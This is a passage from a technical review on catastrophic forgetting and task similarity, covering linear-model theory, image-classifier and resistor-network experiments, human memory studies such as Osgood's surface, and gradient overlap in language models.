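Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning*, derived exact formulas for a linear student network with a single output layer that both tasks share. A small number of hidden variables generate both the inputs and the correct answers, so the two tasks can differ in how these variables appear in the inputs (the features) or in how they determine the answers (the readout). Here, s_F is the correlation between the tasks' features, s_R is the correlation between their readouts, and error is scaled so that an untrained network has an error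 of 1.

After task A, the student's output on an input from B is s_F times the output that A's readout would require. Its squared error on B is therefore 1 − 2 s_F s_R + s_F². Transfer is the improvement over an untrained network:

transfer = s_F (2 s_R − s_F)

Training on B then removes this error, and a share s_F of the correction carries over to inputs from A. Squaring gives

forgetting = s_F² (1 − 2 s_F s_R + s_F²)

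As in the one-example linear model, forgetting is how much of B remains to be learned multiplied by how much of the correction reaches A. The table shows the result for each combination, using 0.9 for "similar" and 0.1 for "different". The numbers come from the formulas, and the examples are only illustrations.

| Features | Readout | Example | Transfer | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | Cats or dogs in photographs from one camera, then from another | 0.81 | 0.15 |
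| Similar | Different | Odd or even digits, then digits up to 4 or above 4 | −0.63 | 1.32 |
| Different | Similar | Counting blue squares, then red circles | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Different | Different | Naming handwritten digits, then judging the sentiment of reviews | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Similar features with different readouts are the worst combination for both measures. A forgetting score above 1 means the student does worse on A than before it learned anything. In the digit example, suppose one output means "odd" in the first task and "above 4" in the second. The correct output is the same for six digits but reversed for 1, 3, 6 and 8. The network recognises these digits as well as before, so it gives the new answers at full strength. Different features with similar readouts are fairly harmless. Features that respond to red circles hardly respond to blue squares, so changing how the network uses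 them has little effect on the older task.

Differentiating the general formula shows that forgetting peaks at an intermediate feature similarity only if s_R is above √8/3, or about 0.94. Below that, forgetting keeps rising as the features become more alike. With identical readouts, forgetting is s_F²(1 − s_F)², which peaks at s_F = 0.5 and matches the worst case that Goldfarb and colleagues found for highly overparameterised linear models.

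Hiratani tested these predictions on a nonlinear network with one hidden layer, trained to take images of handwritten digits and output numbers computed from each digit's binary code. Hiratani varied the features by shuffling some of the pixels and the readout by changing the computation. With the same pixels and an unrelated computation, transfer and retention both fell below the level of an untrained network. With shuffled pixels and the same computation, the network retained the old task well, but having learned it didn't help with the new one. The pixel-shuffling benchmarks common in research on forgetting therefore mostly test a relatively harmless kind of dissimilarity.

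Identical features with unrelated readouts are the worst case for Hiratani's student, yet they caused little lasting forgetting in the simulations by Lee and colleagues. The results differ because a student with a separate head for each task can keep its features and first readout while it learns a second. With only one output layer, the same input would need two different answers, and the later answer replaces the earlier one, as in the reversed-answer case for linear models.

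Language models use one output layer for every task, which is closer to Hiratani's setup, although the wording of a prompt often distinguishes one task from another. If the result carries over to them, a refusal habit would be most at risk from training on similar requests that call for different responses, whatever the purpose of that training.

### Lazy and rich training

How much a network's features change during training depends on its size, starting weights and learning rate. In "lazy" training the features hardly change, and the network behaves like a linear model whose inputs are the output gradients ∇f. In "rich" training the features change substantially, as in the teacher-student experiments by Lee and colleagues.

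Doan and colleagues analysed the lazy case, in which ∇f is fixed and the output on an old input changes by ∇f · Δw. Their formula for forgetting includes the overlap, what the network still has to learn of B, and how strongly task A's examples vary along each direction. If the last two factors stay the same, the upper bound on forgetting grows with the overlap. They tested this on 15 successive tasks in which the network had to recognise digits at different rotations. Accuracy on the first task fell further when that task overlapped more with the last one.

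They measure forgetting by the squared change in the network's outputs rather than the rise in its error, so correcting a wrong answer to one of A's questions would also count as forgetting. The assumption of fixed features was only partly accurate in their own experiments. The gradients ∇f stopped changing after the first task on a set of photographs but kept changing on the digit tasks.

Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, treated laziness as a matter of degree, using a setting, γ₀, that adjusts the network's output scale and learning rate. Training is lazy when γ₀ is near 0 and rich when it is 1. On photographs divided into successive tasks, forgetting stayed low until γ₀ reached about 0.1, then rose sharply along with the amount of feature change. They also varied task similarity by shuffling fewer or more pixels in images of digits. When tasks were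 more similar, features changed less and the sharp rise in forgetting came at a higher γ₀.

When each task contained many classes of photographs, which made the tasks more alike, forgetting fell again at high γ₀ despite the greater feature learning. The features learned on the first task apparently also suited the subsequent tasks, so training on them was effectively lazy. Graldi and colleagues call this a pretraining effect.

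These results may also help explain conflicting findings about network size. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis in which wider networks forget less, with diminishing returns. In the experiments by Graldi and colleagues, extra width reduced forgetting only where it made training lazier, except in cases with a pretraining effect.

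In both lazy and rich training, the rate of forgetting at each moment is the negative of the gradient product from the first-order rule, summed over all pairs of examples from the two tasks. In lazy training the output gradients are constant, so the overlap between the tasks stays the same as it was at the switch to B. In rich training the gradients change as the network learns B, so two tasks that barely overlapped at the switch may overlap considerably later.

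### Which assumptions produce the disagreement

As tasks become more alike, forgetting increases in the analysis by Doan and colleagues, decreases in the unspecialised students of Jarvis and colleagues, and first increases and then decreases in the specialised students of Lee and colleagues. In their 2021 paper, Lee and colleagues name lazy training as the key difference between their results and Doan's. That cannot be the whole explanation, because linear models also have fixed features, and their forgetting still peaks at intermediate similarity.

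A more basic difference is in the unlearned part of B, which is a separate quantity in Doan's bound. In the linear models with a peak, this part shrinks as the tasks become more alike. Rich training adds another way for forgetting to be low when tasks are very different, since the new task can use idle units if there are any.

The results also depend on how long the networks have trained. In the 2021 teacher-student simulations with ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs, forgetting peaked at intermediate similarity, but after longer training it declined steadily as similarity increased. Hiratani's network also lost its dip in retention at intermediate similarity after long training. When Lee and colleagues switched tasks before the student had learned A properly, forgetting no longer started fastest for the most similar teachers, and training on B briefly improved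 performance on A.

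## Experiments on small networks

In experiments with real images, researchers vary task similarity by choosing categories that look similar or different to people, or by distorting the images by a known amount. But tasks that seem similar to people may not be similar to a network, and the best-known experiments on the subject had this problem.

### Which layers change

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu trained three standard types of image classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on pairs of tasks. One pair came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The networks first learned to tell apart aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, then dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, with a separate head for each task. Another pair came from CIFAR-100, which sorts 100 categories into 20 broader groups. Both tasks shared one head and used the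 same broad groups as labels, but the examples changed, so "aquatic mammals" might mean dolphins in task A and whales in task B.

The early layers of these image classifiers detect simple features such as edges. Training on task B left the early layers almost unchanged but altered the layers near the output considerably. Centred kernel alignment, comparing activations from before and after task B, showed this pattern in all three types of network. Freezing the early layers during task B barely affected how well the networks learned it. Restoring the later layers to their weights from the end of task A raised accuracy on A much more than restoring the early layers did.

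The 2021 version of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* also compared the main directions in which the activations varied. In the later layers, the network's response to task A's images had become more like its response to task B's images than like its earlier response to A. The same thing happened in networks that had to detect a smile or an open mouth in photographs of faces.

Even so, most of the information about task A was still in the network. Ramasesh and colleagues trained a new linear readout to recognise task A's categories from the internal activations of networks that had since learned task B. As a control, they did the same with untrained networks. The table gives accuracy on task A.

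| Network | Before task B | After task B | After task B, with a new readout | Untrained network, with a new readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 86.9% | 47.5% | 80.2% | 44.7% |
| ResNet | 77.1% | 59.2% | 75.9% | 42.0% |
| VGG | 79.7% | 58.8% | 79.0% | 54.3% |

The new readout could use every layer, and it relied more on the earlier layers after task B than before. So the later layers may well have lost the information, while the earlier ones kept enough to recover the answers.

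Some of the forgetting came from giving task B a head with random starting weights. When the researchers trained only the new head for up to five passes through the data before training the whole network, all three types forgot less of task A and learned B about as well. This fits the teacher-student simulations, in which a new head caused some forgetting even when the two tasks needed identical features.

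### When similar tasks do less damage, and when they do more

Two experiments by Ramasesh and colleagues seem to contradict each other. In one, a network learned to tell apart two animals, such as deer and dogs, and then either two more animals (cats and horses) or two objects (planes and cars). It forgot less of the first task when the second was also about animals. A network that started with objects likewise forgot less when the second task was about objects, so similar tasks did less damage.

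In the other experiment, the first task had four categories: deer, dogs, ships and trucks. When the network then learned to distinguish cats from horses, its recognition of the similar categories, deer and dogs, this time declined more than its recognition of ships and trucks. The results were consistent across the three types of network, except that in VGG, recognition of trucks followed the pattern for animals and declined more after later training on animals than after later training on objects.

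The proposed explanation is that forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity, and that the first task determines which side of the peak the second task falls on. A network trained only on animals has not had to represent objects differently from animals. It therefore represents both possible second tasks as fairly similar to the first, and the slightly less similar one causes more forgetting. A network that has learned all four categories has had to separate animals from objects, so its representations of cats and horses are different enough from those of ships and trucks that further training on the animals causes little forgetting of the objects. On this account, similarity depends on what the first training taught the network to distinguish, as well as on the images themselves.

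Ramasesh and colleagues support the explanation with a simplified model in which training on task B changes only the readout, not the features learned on task A. As in the linear models, forgetting depends on the overlap between old and new images and on the error that remains on task B. To test the effect of overlap, they took a small network trained on cars and planes and rotated the features of the second task (cats and horses) away from those of the first. Large rotations greatly reduced forgetting, even though the readout weights still changed a lot.

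The explanation came after the two conflicting results, so those results can't count as a test of it. They are also hard to compare, because the two-category experiment compares the effects of different second tasks, whereas the four-category experiment compares old categories within a single network. A cleaner test is to change only the first training. Ramasesh and colleagues did this by adding an "other" category to a two-category first task, using images from all the CIFAR-10 categories that appeared in neither task. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and it forgot less when it later learned the second task.

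A CIFAR-100 experiment with a single head had a similar result. The network first learned six groups: electrical devices, food containers, vehicles, large carnivores, medium mammals and small mammals. The researchers then changed the animals in the two mammal groups, for example replacing foxes and porcupines with possums and raccoons. Among the four unchanged groups, performance dropped most for large carnivores.

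If this carries over to behavioural traits, a trait is more likely to survive when earlier training has taught the network to distinguish the situations where the trait applies from those in later training.

### The blending experiment

To look for the peak directly, Ramasesh and colleagues blended the two tasks. Each training image for task B was a weighted average of a new image and an old one:

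blended image = λ × new image + (1 − λ) × old image

The labels were blended in the same proportions. At λ = 0 the network continues training on task A, and at λ = 1 it trains on an unblended task about a different kind of thing. Forgetting was greatest at intermediate values of λ.

This is the most direct evidence for a peak in an ordinary image classifier, but the setting favours finding one. The first task included the "other" category, which reduces forgetting when the tasks are dissimilar. The earlier results with two categories suggest that, without it, forgetting might have kept rising as the tasks became less alike. Blending also changes the labels, as in the clothing experiment by Lee and colleagues. The old image is still visible in an evenly blended picture, but the network has to give the picture a label that is only half the old one. Part of the peak may therefore come from conflicting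 labels rather than partly shared features.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) offers a feature-level mechanism for the peak. Tasks that shared features but needed them in misaligned forms caused more forgetting than tasks with entirely separate features. This comparison covers the middle and the dissimilar end of the curve, where most of the disagreement lies. When tasks shared features, the old features faded and overlapped more with others, so their readouts received a noisier signal. This damage was worse in deeper networks.

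Common remedies for forgetting seem to work by making a network's representations of the two tasks either very different or very similar, both of which limit the harm. According to the 2021 version of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, mixing old examples into the new training led networks to store the two tasks in nearly perpendicular directions in the later layers. Penalising changes to the weights that mattered for task A instead led networks to use much the same features for both tasks, even near the output. Both remedies kept the later layers' response to old images more stable.

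### Shuffled pixels and network size

Goldfarb and colleagues varied the inputs and kept the answers fixed. They shuffled the pixels in a central square of each image of a handwritten digit, using the same shuffle for every image in a task. The images measure 28 by 28 pixels, so a square of width 0 leaves the tasks identical and a square of width 28 scrambles the whole image. The networks were 400 units wide and were trained for 100 passes through the data on each task.

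Forgetting was greatest when the shuffled square was about 16 to 24 pixels across, covering 33% to 73% of the image. As the square grew, feature-kernel overlap between the original and shuffled digits fell steadily from very high to very low, so forgetting peaked at intermediate similarity by this measure. A harder version with 26 handwritten letters also produced a peak in forgetting.

The peak's position roughly agrees with the linear theory, which predicts it where the rotation involves half of the dimensions. A square 20 pixels across covers 51% of the image. The agreement can't be exact, because the edges of these images are mostly blank and shuffling them alone would change little.

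In much narrower networks, with 20 units for digits and 40 for letters, the peak was less pronounced, and completely shuffled tasks caused about as much forgetting as partly shuffled ones. These networks still fitted their training data and did about as well on a single task as the wide ones, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the change. This change matches the linear theory and Goldfarb and colleagues' simulations of linear models with noisy data. In the simulations, forgetting peaked at intermediate similarity with 3,000 dimensions, but was greatest for the least similar tasks with 500.

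Ramasesh and colleagues found that changing the number of weights by a factor of about ten had little effect on how much accuracy their networks lost between two CIFAR-10 tasks. But they tested size with only one kind of task pair, five categories followed by the other five. If width matters mainly when tasks are dissimilar, an experiment at one level of similarity could easily miss its effect.

### The same inputs with different answers

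*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* varies only the required outputs between tasks. Each simulated circuit has two input nodes with fixed voltages, an output node whose voltage is read as the answer, and adjustable connections between them. Task A requires an output of 1 for input voltages (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1). Task B requires α and 1 − α for the same inputs, with α going from 1 (the same task) to 0 (the reverse) in steps of 0.25. Forgetting was absent or slightly negative when the tasks were identical and grew as Task B approached the reverse of Task A, with no peak in between.

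The physics of the circuit accounts for this shape. The output voltage is always a weighted average of the two input voltages, so a circuit that gives p for (1, 0) must give 1 − p for (0, 1). However many connections it has, its behaviour on these tasks comes down to the single number p. The average squared error is (1 − p)² on task A and (p − α)² on task B. Training on B until the error disappears sets p to α, which leaves an error of (1 − α)² on task A:

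| α | Error on A after fully learning B |
|---|---|
| 1 (same task) | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0 (reversed task) | 1 |

In one run with the reversed task, the final error on B was 0.088. This implies a p of about 0.297 and an error of 0.494 on task A, which matches the value the study reports. The same reasoning explains why the order and spacing of B's answers predicted forgetting so well in the experiment with random answers, since the best p for task B depends only on the difference between its two required outputs.

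Enlarging the circuit from 40 to 320 nodes made little difference to forgetting. Increasing training from 300 to 3,000 steps per task raised it from 0.21–0.24 to 0.78–0.80, because the shorter training had left task B half learned. The strongest uniform penalty on changes to the connections cut forgetting from 0.257 to 0.036 but raised the final error on B from 0.192 to 0.456. Because the circuit has a single number to set, it can keep task A only to the extent that it fails to learn task B.

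During task B, the circuits also changed mainly the connections that task A relied on. The 10% of connections that changed most accounted for 77% of the total change, and the size of a connection's change correlated strongly (0.89) with the current it had carried for task A. The circuits receive the same inputs in both tasks, so they cannot tell the tasks apart. A network that could might have used other connections for task B.

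### Overlapping categories

Cao and colleagues tested similarity in networks with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, comparable to the wide networks of Goldfarb and colleagues. Each network learned six tasks in turn, and the researchers chose how closely the last task resembled the first. They measured forgetting as the average change in accuracy on the first five tasks, from when the network had just learned each one to the end of the sequence.

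One version of the experiment used shuffled digits and changed only the inputs. The other used CIFAR-100, with ten categories per task and one head with 100 outputs, so replacing categories changed both the inputs and the answers.

| Difference between the first and last tasks | Shuffled digits: average change in accuracy | CIFAR-100: average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.6 points | −22.4 points |
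| 40% | −4.5 points | −23.7 points |
| 100% | −5.5 points | −26.5 points |

Forgetting rises with dissimilarity in both columns. For CIFAR-100, the experiment's design explains much of this. When the last task has the same categories as the first, the network trains on them again after four other tasks have already caused most of the forgetting. Replacing the categories removes this retraining. The averages make the effect look small because they cover five tasks. If the whole difference of 4.2 points between the top and bottom rows came from the first task, accuracy on that task alone would differ by about 21 points.

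The shuffled-digit results are harder to reconcile with the peak that Goldfarb and colleagues found. Short training is a plausible reason. Cao and colleagues gave the network a single pass through 2,500 images per task in batches of 128, or about 20 weight updates. In the teacher-student simulations, the usual pattern also changed when the student had not properly learned task A before the switch. More data per task made forgetting worse on shuffled digits, with the average going from +3.0 to −15.6 points when the number of images rose from 1,500 to 5,000.

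Three levels of similarity are also too few to rule out a peak. Most of the increase on shuffled digits had occurred by 40%, and forgetting could have risen further and fallen again before 100%. The CIFAR-100 experiment covers the range better, because Cao and colleagues also plotted forgetting in finer steps, and it still rose with the number of replaced categories.

In a related experiment, they moved a task resembling the first one from second place to the end of the sequence. The average change in accuracy fell from +5.9 to +5.3 points on shuffled digits and from +2.0 to −0.5 on CIFAR-100. They took this as a reason to keep similar tasks close together. However, the average excludes the last task, so moving the similar task also changes which tasks are averaged.

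### Learning routes by trial and error

Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, looked for an effect of similarity in an agent that learned by reinforcement and used a table instead of a neural network. The agent had to cross a maze-like map from the western edge to the eastern edge in as few steps as possible, and received a reward only when it reached the goal. Its table held an estimated value for each available move at each junction, and it updated the entries for the moves it made.

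To create similar tasks, Graham shifted 3, 5 or 15 points that determined the layout in the middle of the map. The agent made 2,500 practice runs on the original map and another 2,500 on an altered one, then returned to the original. Over a hundred trials at each of the three sizes, Graham found no statistically significant evidence that similarity independently affected forgetting. For the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was high for the most similar maps, fell by about half for slightly less similar ones, and rose again as the maps became less alike. This is the opposite of a peak, but results varied by thousands of steps between runs, and very few maps fell at the most dissimilar end.

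The experiment covered a narrow range of tasks. On a scale where 1 means an unrelated layout, the alterations went from 0 to 0.25, and at 0.25 the positions of the movable points still had a correlation of 0.92 with the originals. Small shifts can change which junctions connect, so some of these maps may have differed more than that figure suggests. But the tasks were mostly similar, so the experiment could not have shown a fall in forgetting for unrelated ones.

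The measure of forgetting also adds noise. Graham used the absolute difference in the number of steps before and after the second training, so even an agent that found a shorter route counted as having forgotten. The agent chose its moves partly at random during the test, so its route could vary in length without any change to the table.

A lookup table also lacks the mechanism behind the peak in neural networks, because it has no learned features for two tasks to share. The altered maps change where moves lead, and therefore which moves are best, but a table entry changes only when the agent makes the corresponding move during the new training. The lack of a clear effect here is therefore weak evidence against a peak in networks that learn features.

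## Experiments on human memory

Psychologists proposed that forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity, and more than ninety years later Ramasesh and colleagues looked for that peak in image classifiers. Psychologists use the term "retroactive interference" for forgetting caused by later learning. In a typical experiment, people memorise one list, study a second, and then try to recall the first.

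### The Skaggs-Robinson hypothesis

Early researchers disagreed about whether similarity affects how much new learning interferes with memory of earlier material. According to MacLeod's *Interference theory*, Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker, who named this effect in 1900, thought similarity didn't matter. In 1920 E. S. Robinson had 15 people study four-digit numbers for three minutes and then spend three minutes on another activity. Studying more four-digit numbers made recall of the first set considerably worse. Multiplying numbers, studying consonants or poetry, and reading prose did much less harm.

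Studying the same list again improves recall, although Robinson's result alone suggests that interference grows with similarity. The Skaggs-Robinson hypothesis, named after papers by Skaggs (1925) and Robinson (1927), accommodates both facts. In the version quoted in Rowe's *The Contiguity Principle and the Skaggs-Robinson Hypothesis* (1955), recall of the first list is best when the second is nearly identical, falls to a minimum as the lists become less alike, and then partly recovers. The hypothesis is also called the "similarity paradox" (Arnould, *Skaggs-Robinson hypothesis*).

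Thirty years after Skaggs's paper, Rowe wrote that several studies had suggested parts of the curve but that no single experiment had demonstrated all of it. MacLeod reports that Robinson himself came to doubt that anyone could measure similarity well enough to settle the matter.

### Osgood's surface

In 1949 Charles Osgood replaced the single scale of similarity with two. His proposal concerns pairs of words, in which the first word is a cue and the second is the response that people must give to it. A later pair can resemble an earlier one in its cue, in its response, or in both. Osgood drew the effect on memory as a surface above these two dimensions, with its height showing how much the later pair helps or harms recall of the earlier one. Three of its edges follow from simple cases:

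- If the cue stays the same, an unrelated response does the most harm. The harm shrinks as the new response becomes more like the old one and turns into a benefit before the two are identical.
- If the response is unrelated, the harm fades as the cue changes, and disappears when the cue is unrelated too.
- If the response stays the same, an unrelated cue has no effect, and the benefit grows as the cues become more alike.

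The Skaggs-Robinson curve is one path across this surface. It starts at an identical pair, where recall is highest. Replacing the response lowers recall to its minimum, and then replacing the cue as well raises it to the level of no effect. Other paths have no dip. For example, replacing only the cue just removes the benefit of practice.

Hiratani's formula for networks with a single output layer has a similar shape to Osgood's surface, if cues correspond to features and responses to the readout. In both, the worst case is a familiar input that requires an unrelated answer. Osgood's surface also includes benefits, which Hiratani's forgetting score does not. The formula assumes that the network has learned task A as well as it can, so more practice cannot help, whereas people's memories fade and leave room for improvement.

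### Testing the surface with word pairs

Most of the surface went untested for decades. In *Semantic relatedness retroactively boosts memory and promotes memory interdependence across episodes* (2022), Antony, Romero and colleagues tested it in five experiments with 200 students each. The students first learned 45 pairs of unrelated words, such as "sick–push". In a second round, a fifth of the pairs came back unchanged, a fifth had a new response, a fifth had a new cue, and a fifth had both. The remaining fifth did not reappear and served as a control. Across students, each pair was used in all five conditions, so easy and hard pairs affected every condition equally.

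In four of the experiments, students practised each pair until they had recalled it correctly once. The researchers varied the delay before the final test and how closely each new word was related to the one it replaced. In two experiments, all the new words were close associates. In the other two, they ranged from close associates ("blue" and "red") to unrelated words ("sap" and "laugh"). The table compares recall of the original pairs with recall of the control pairs.

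| Second pair, after "sick–push" | Close associates, 5 minutes | Close associates, 48 hours | Wide range, 5 minutes | Wide range, 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (sick–push) | Better | Better | Better | Better |
| New cue (ill–push) | Better | Better | No difference | Better |
| New response (sick–shove) | Better | Better | Worse | Better |
| Both new (ill–shove) | No difference | Better | No difference | No difference |

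Interference appeared in only one of these sixteen cases, when the cue stayed the same, the new responses varied widely in relatedness and the test came soon afterwards. In that experiment, the fitted line puts recall 14 percentage points below the control for unrelated responses (relatedness of zero) and about equal to the control for closely related ones. After 48 hours, unrelated responses did almost no harm and closely related ones improved recall by nearly 20 points. *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* (2026) notes that Underwood and Briggs had found long before that interference shrinks over a day or two.

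Osgood was right that related responses do less harm than unrelated ones and can help. He also predicted that learning a new cue for the same response would help more when the cues were more alike. Learning a new cue usually did help, but no single experiment found that the benefit increased significantly with cue similarity. Antony and colleagues found a weak effect only when they combined experiments. They also concluded that no single surface can describe the results, because its shape depends on the delay and on how related the words are overall. The change from harm to benefit that Osgood expected along one edge of the surface appeared only in comparisons between experiments.

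With the cue held constant, Antony and colleagues found that interference was greatest for the least related responses, rather than peaking at intermediate similarity. However, all the responses were words, and they cite older studies in which interference fell again when the two sets of material belonged to different categories, such as numbers and letters. They suggest that with a wider range of materials, interference might rise and then fall as similarity decreases.

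The researchers suggest that relatedness helps because a new pair reminds people of the old one, which they then rehearse while learning the new one. In support of this, students tended to remember both pairs or forget both when the responses were closely related, and they did not confuse the lists more often. But the researchers didn't ask students whether they had been thinking of the old pairs. A network in ordinary training has no equivalent of this reminding and rehearsal, so the benefits of relatedness may carry over to networks less well than the harm from conflicting answers.

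The pairs with both words changed come closest to unrelated training, and in the wide-range experiments they did no measurable harm. However, the students who saw no replacement for a control pair still had 36 other pairs to learn in the second round. If learning anything new causes some forgetting, the control pairs would have been affected too, and the comparison would not show the effect. MacLeod describes evidence for such an effect. Müller and Pilzecker found that people remembered nonsense syllables less well if they described landscape paintings before the test, and a 1924 study found much less forgetting after sleep than after the same time awake.

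### Learning two rules in succession

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) gave people and networks the same pair of tasks. In task A, people learned where six imaginary plants grew on a circular dial in summer and in winter. A plant's winter location was at a fixed angle from its summer location, such as 120° clockwise. On each turn, people guessed the summer location, saw the correct one, and then guessed the winter location, which they could work out if they had discovered the rule.

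After 120 guesses, task B began without warning, with six new plants. The rule stayed the same for one group, shifted by 30° for the "near" group, and shifted by 180° for the "far" group. After another 120 guesses, the original plants returned. People still saw the correct summer locations but no longer received feedback on winter, so their winter guesses showed which rule they were using. The analysis included 305 people, about a hundred per group.

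Holton and colleagues trained a linear network with a hidden layer for each person, presenting the plants in the same order that person had seen them. Each plant had its own input, so the inputs for tasks A and B were orthogonal. In the linear models without a hidden layer, learning one task could not have affected the other under these conditions. In these networks it could, because all the plants shared the weights from the hidden layer to the answers.

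The researchers measured transfer by comparing winter accuracy in the last round of A with accuracy in the first round of B. They scored accuracy from 0, for a guess on the opposite side of the dial, to 1. The networks began B by applying rule A to the new plants, so their accuracy fell by about 0.14 more with a near rule than with an unchanged one, and by 0.94 more with a far rule. People showed the same order, with the near group doing better than the far group by 0.93 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

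When learners returned to task A, the researchers estimated how likely each was to use rule B. The near networks had lost rule A completely and applied rule B to the old plants, while the far networks went back to rule A without any interference. People in the near group also used rule B more often than those in the far group, but the difference was smaller (d = 0.53). The effect was similar in the original sample (0.55) and in a replication (0.50).

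According to *Semantic relatedness proactively benefits learning, memory, and interdependence across episodes* (2024), Osgood used one surface for both the effect of new learning on old memories and the effect of old memories on new learning. The two effects went in opposite directions here, since the near rule was easier to learn than the far rule but did more damage to the old rule.

### Shared and separate subspaces

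The networks' hidden layers show how this happened. After task A, the hidden activity for its plants lay in a two-dimensional plane, or subspace. Near networks placed the new plants in the same plane and adjusted the shared output weights to fit rule B. This also changed the winter answers for the old plants, though none of them appeared in training on B. Far networks built a second plane at right angles to the first. Their error on B stayed level for a while before it fell, but the output weights that read from the first plane still gave the old answers.

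A 180° shift works like an unrelated task rather than a contradiction because the answers it requires are at right angles to those that fit rule A. A network's full answer for a plant has four numbers, two coordinates for summer and two for winter. For any answer that fits rule A and any that fits the far rule, the dot product of their summer coordinates is exactly the negative of the dot product of their winter coordinates, so the two sum to zero. Reusing the old plane would therefore help with summer as much as it would hurt with winter. With a 30° shift, the planes of required answers are only 15° apart, so the old one is a good starting point.

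Rule A resembles a trait more than a list of facts does, because it governs how the learner treats every plant in the task. The near networks lost it through training on entirely new inputs. A trait may therefore be vulnerable even if later training never includes the situations where it normally appears, as long as the network uses the same features and output weights for both kinds of answer.

### What three levels of similarity can show

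The experiment supports a fall in interference from near to far rules, but it does not show the full shape of the relationship between similarity and interference. Interference is undefined for people whose rule stayed the same, because using rule B is then the correct response. Their errors barely changed when they returned to task A, so the three groups together are at least consistent with the Skaggs-Robinson hypothesis. However, the required answers in the two tasks differed by 0°, 15° or 90°, and the wide gap between 15° and 90° leaves the position of any peak in interference unknown.

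The choice of measure also matters. Using rule B makes a near learner wrong by only 30° but a far learner wrong by 180°. A far learner who uses it on one guess in six would therefore lose as much accuracy, on average, as a near learner who always uses it. This makes no difference for the networks, because the far ones never used rule B, but for people, a difference in how often they used the wrong rule need not mean an equal difference in forgetting.

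As planned, the researchers excluded from the interference analysis anyone who kept using rule A throughout task B. This removed 21 people from the near group but only 7 from the far group. These people never adopted rule B, so they probably would not have used it on returning to task A, and including them would probably have narrowed the gap in interference between the groups.

### Lumpers and splitters

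The average for the near group combines two kinds of learner. Of the 80 people in the analysis, 38 mostly used rule B when they returned to the old plants, and 42 went back to rule A. Holton and colleagues call them "lumpers" and "splitters" respectively, terms Charles Darwin used for naturalists who preferred to merge species or to divide them.

| Measure | Lumpers | Splitters |
|---|---|---|
| Change in winter accuracy at the switch to B | −0.06 | −0.21 |
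| Winter accuracy for a plant without winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on summer locations | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Correctly recalling which half of the study a plant came from | 75.5% | 90.2% |

Lumpers were better at applying the rule to new cases, and splitters at remembering individual plants. This makes it unlikely that one group was simply paying more attention. The difference also means that people given the same two tasks can have very different outcomes, depending on how they learned the first.

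Holton and colleagues reproduced much of this pattern in neural networks by varying the size of the starting weights. Networks with small starting weights trained in the rich regime and always used rule B when they returned to task A. With large starting weights, training was lazy, the probability of using rule B fell to 0.20, and the networks generalised less well, as the splitters did. The match is only in behaviour, because without brain recordings the researchers could not tell whether lumpers store the two tasks in a shared subspace.

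### Learning similar tasks side by side

Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of task similarity during representation learning in brains*, recorded brain activity using magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields. Their 54 participants predicted whether a seed would grow or die. For one seed the answer depended on amounts of water and light, and for another on its position on a map. Half the participants could use the same underlying rule for both seeds, and the other half needed a different rule for each.

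A shared rule lowered accuracy during training from 66.6% to 60.4%, although the researchers had expected it to help. In the group with the shared rule, activity patterns for the two tasks were at first positively correlated. By the later test, the correlation had become negative, as in the other group, and the difference in accuracy was no longer statistically significant. This fits the idea that overlapping representations cause interference, which learners can reduce by separating the representations.

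The experiment by Menghi and colleagues only partly tests the similarity curve. It used two levels of similarity, and participants alternated between the two tasks, so it measured how hard the tasks were to learn together, not how much of one participants forgot after learning the other. Menghi and colleagues suggest that this difference in training may explain why similarity slowed learning in their study but sped up the learning of task B in the study by Holton and colleagues.

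Their network simulations varied similarity more widely. When the two tasks used inputs at right angles, a shared rule did not affect the speed of learning. When the inputs partly overlapped, the shared rule slowed learning, as it had for the participants. When the inputs were identical, the shared rule made learning much faster, because the network could treat the two tasks as one regardless of the seed.

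## Language models: which knowledge and skills are lost

A language model trains on too much text for anyone to place all its earlier tasks on a scale of similarity, the way Holton and colleagues placed their rules for locating plants. Researchers instead measure how much new training data overlaps with particular things the model already knows, then check which of those things it loses. They have looked for this overlap in gradients, internal representations of names, and the parts of the network that different tasks use.

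### Opposed gradients

In the exam-question experiments by Yang and colleagues, losses were concentrated among the answers whose gradients most strongly opposed the new training. On the general-knowledge exam, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights forgot the answers to 188 questions. Of these, 137 were among the roughly 280 questions in the most opposed third, and only 4 were in the least opposed third. In all 20 combinations of five models and four sets of questions, the model forgot more answers from the most opposed third than from the least opposed third, and in 9 of them it forgot none from the least opposed third.

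Yang and colleagues label the most opposed third of the questions "Sim", for similar, and the least opposed third "Dissim". The labels refer to the size of a negative gradient product, not topic similarity, so a "similar" question is one that the new training pushes hardest in the wrong direction. The old and new questions come from the same exam, so the experiment does not compare related subjects with unrelated ones.

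The sizes of the thirds imply that about 840 of the 877 questions the model had answered correctly had a negative gradient product with the new data. Nearly all of the 877 therefore conflicted with the new training, some more strongly than others. The strength of the conflict also depends on the size of the old question's gradient, which tends to be larger when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. The most opposed third may therefore contain many questions that the model answered correctly by a small margin.

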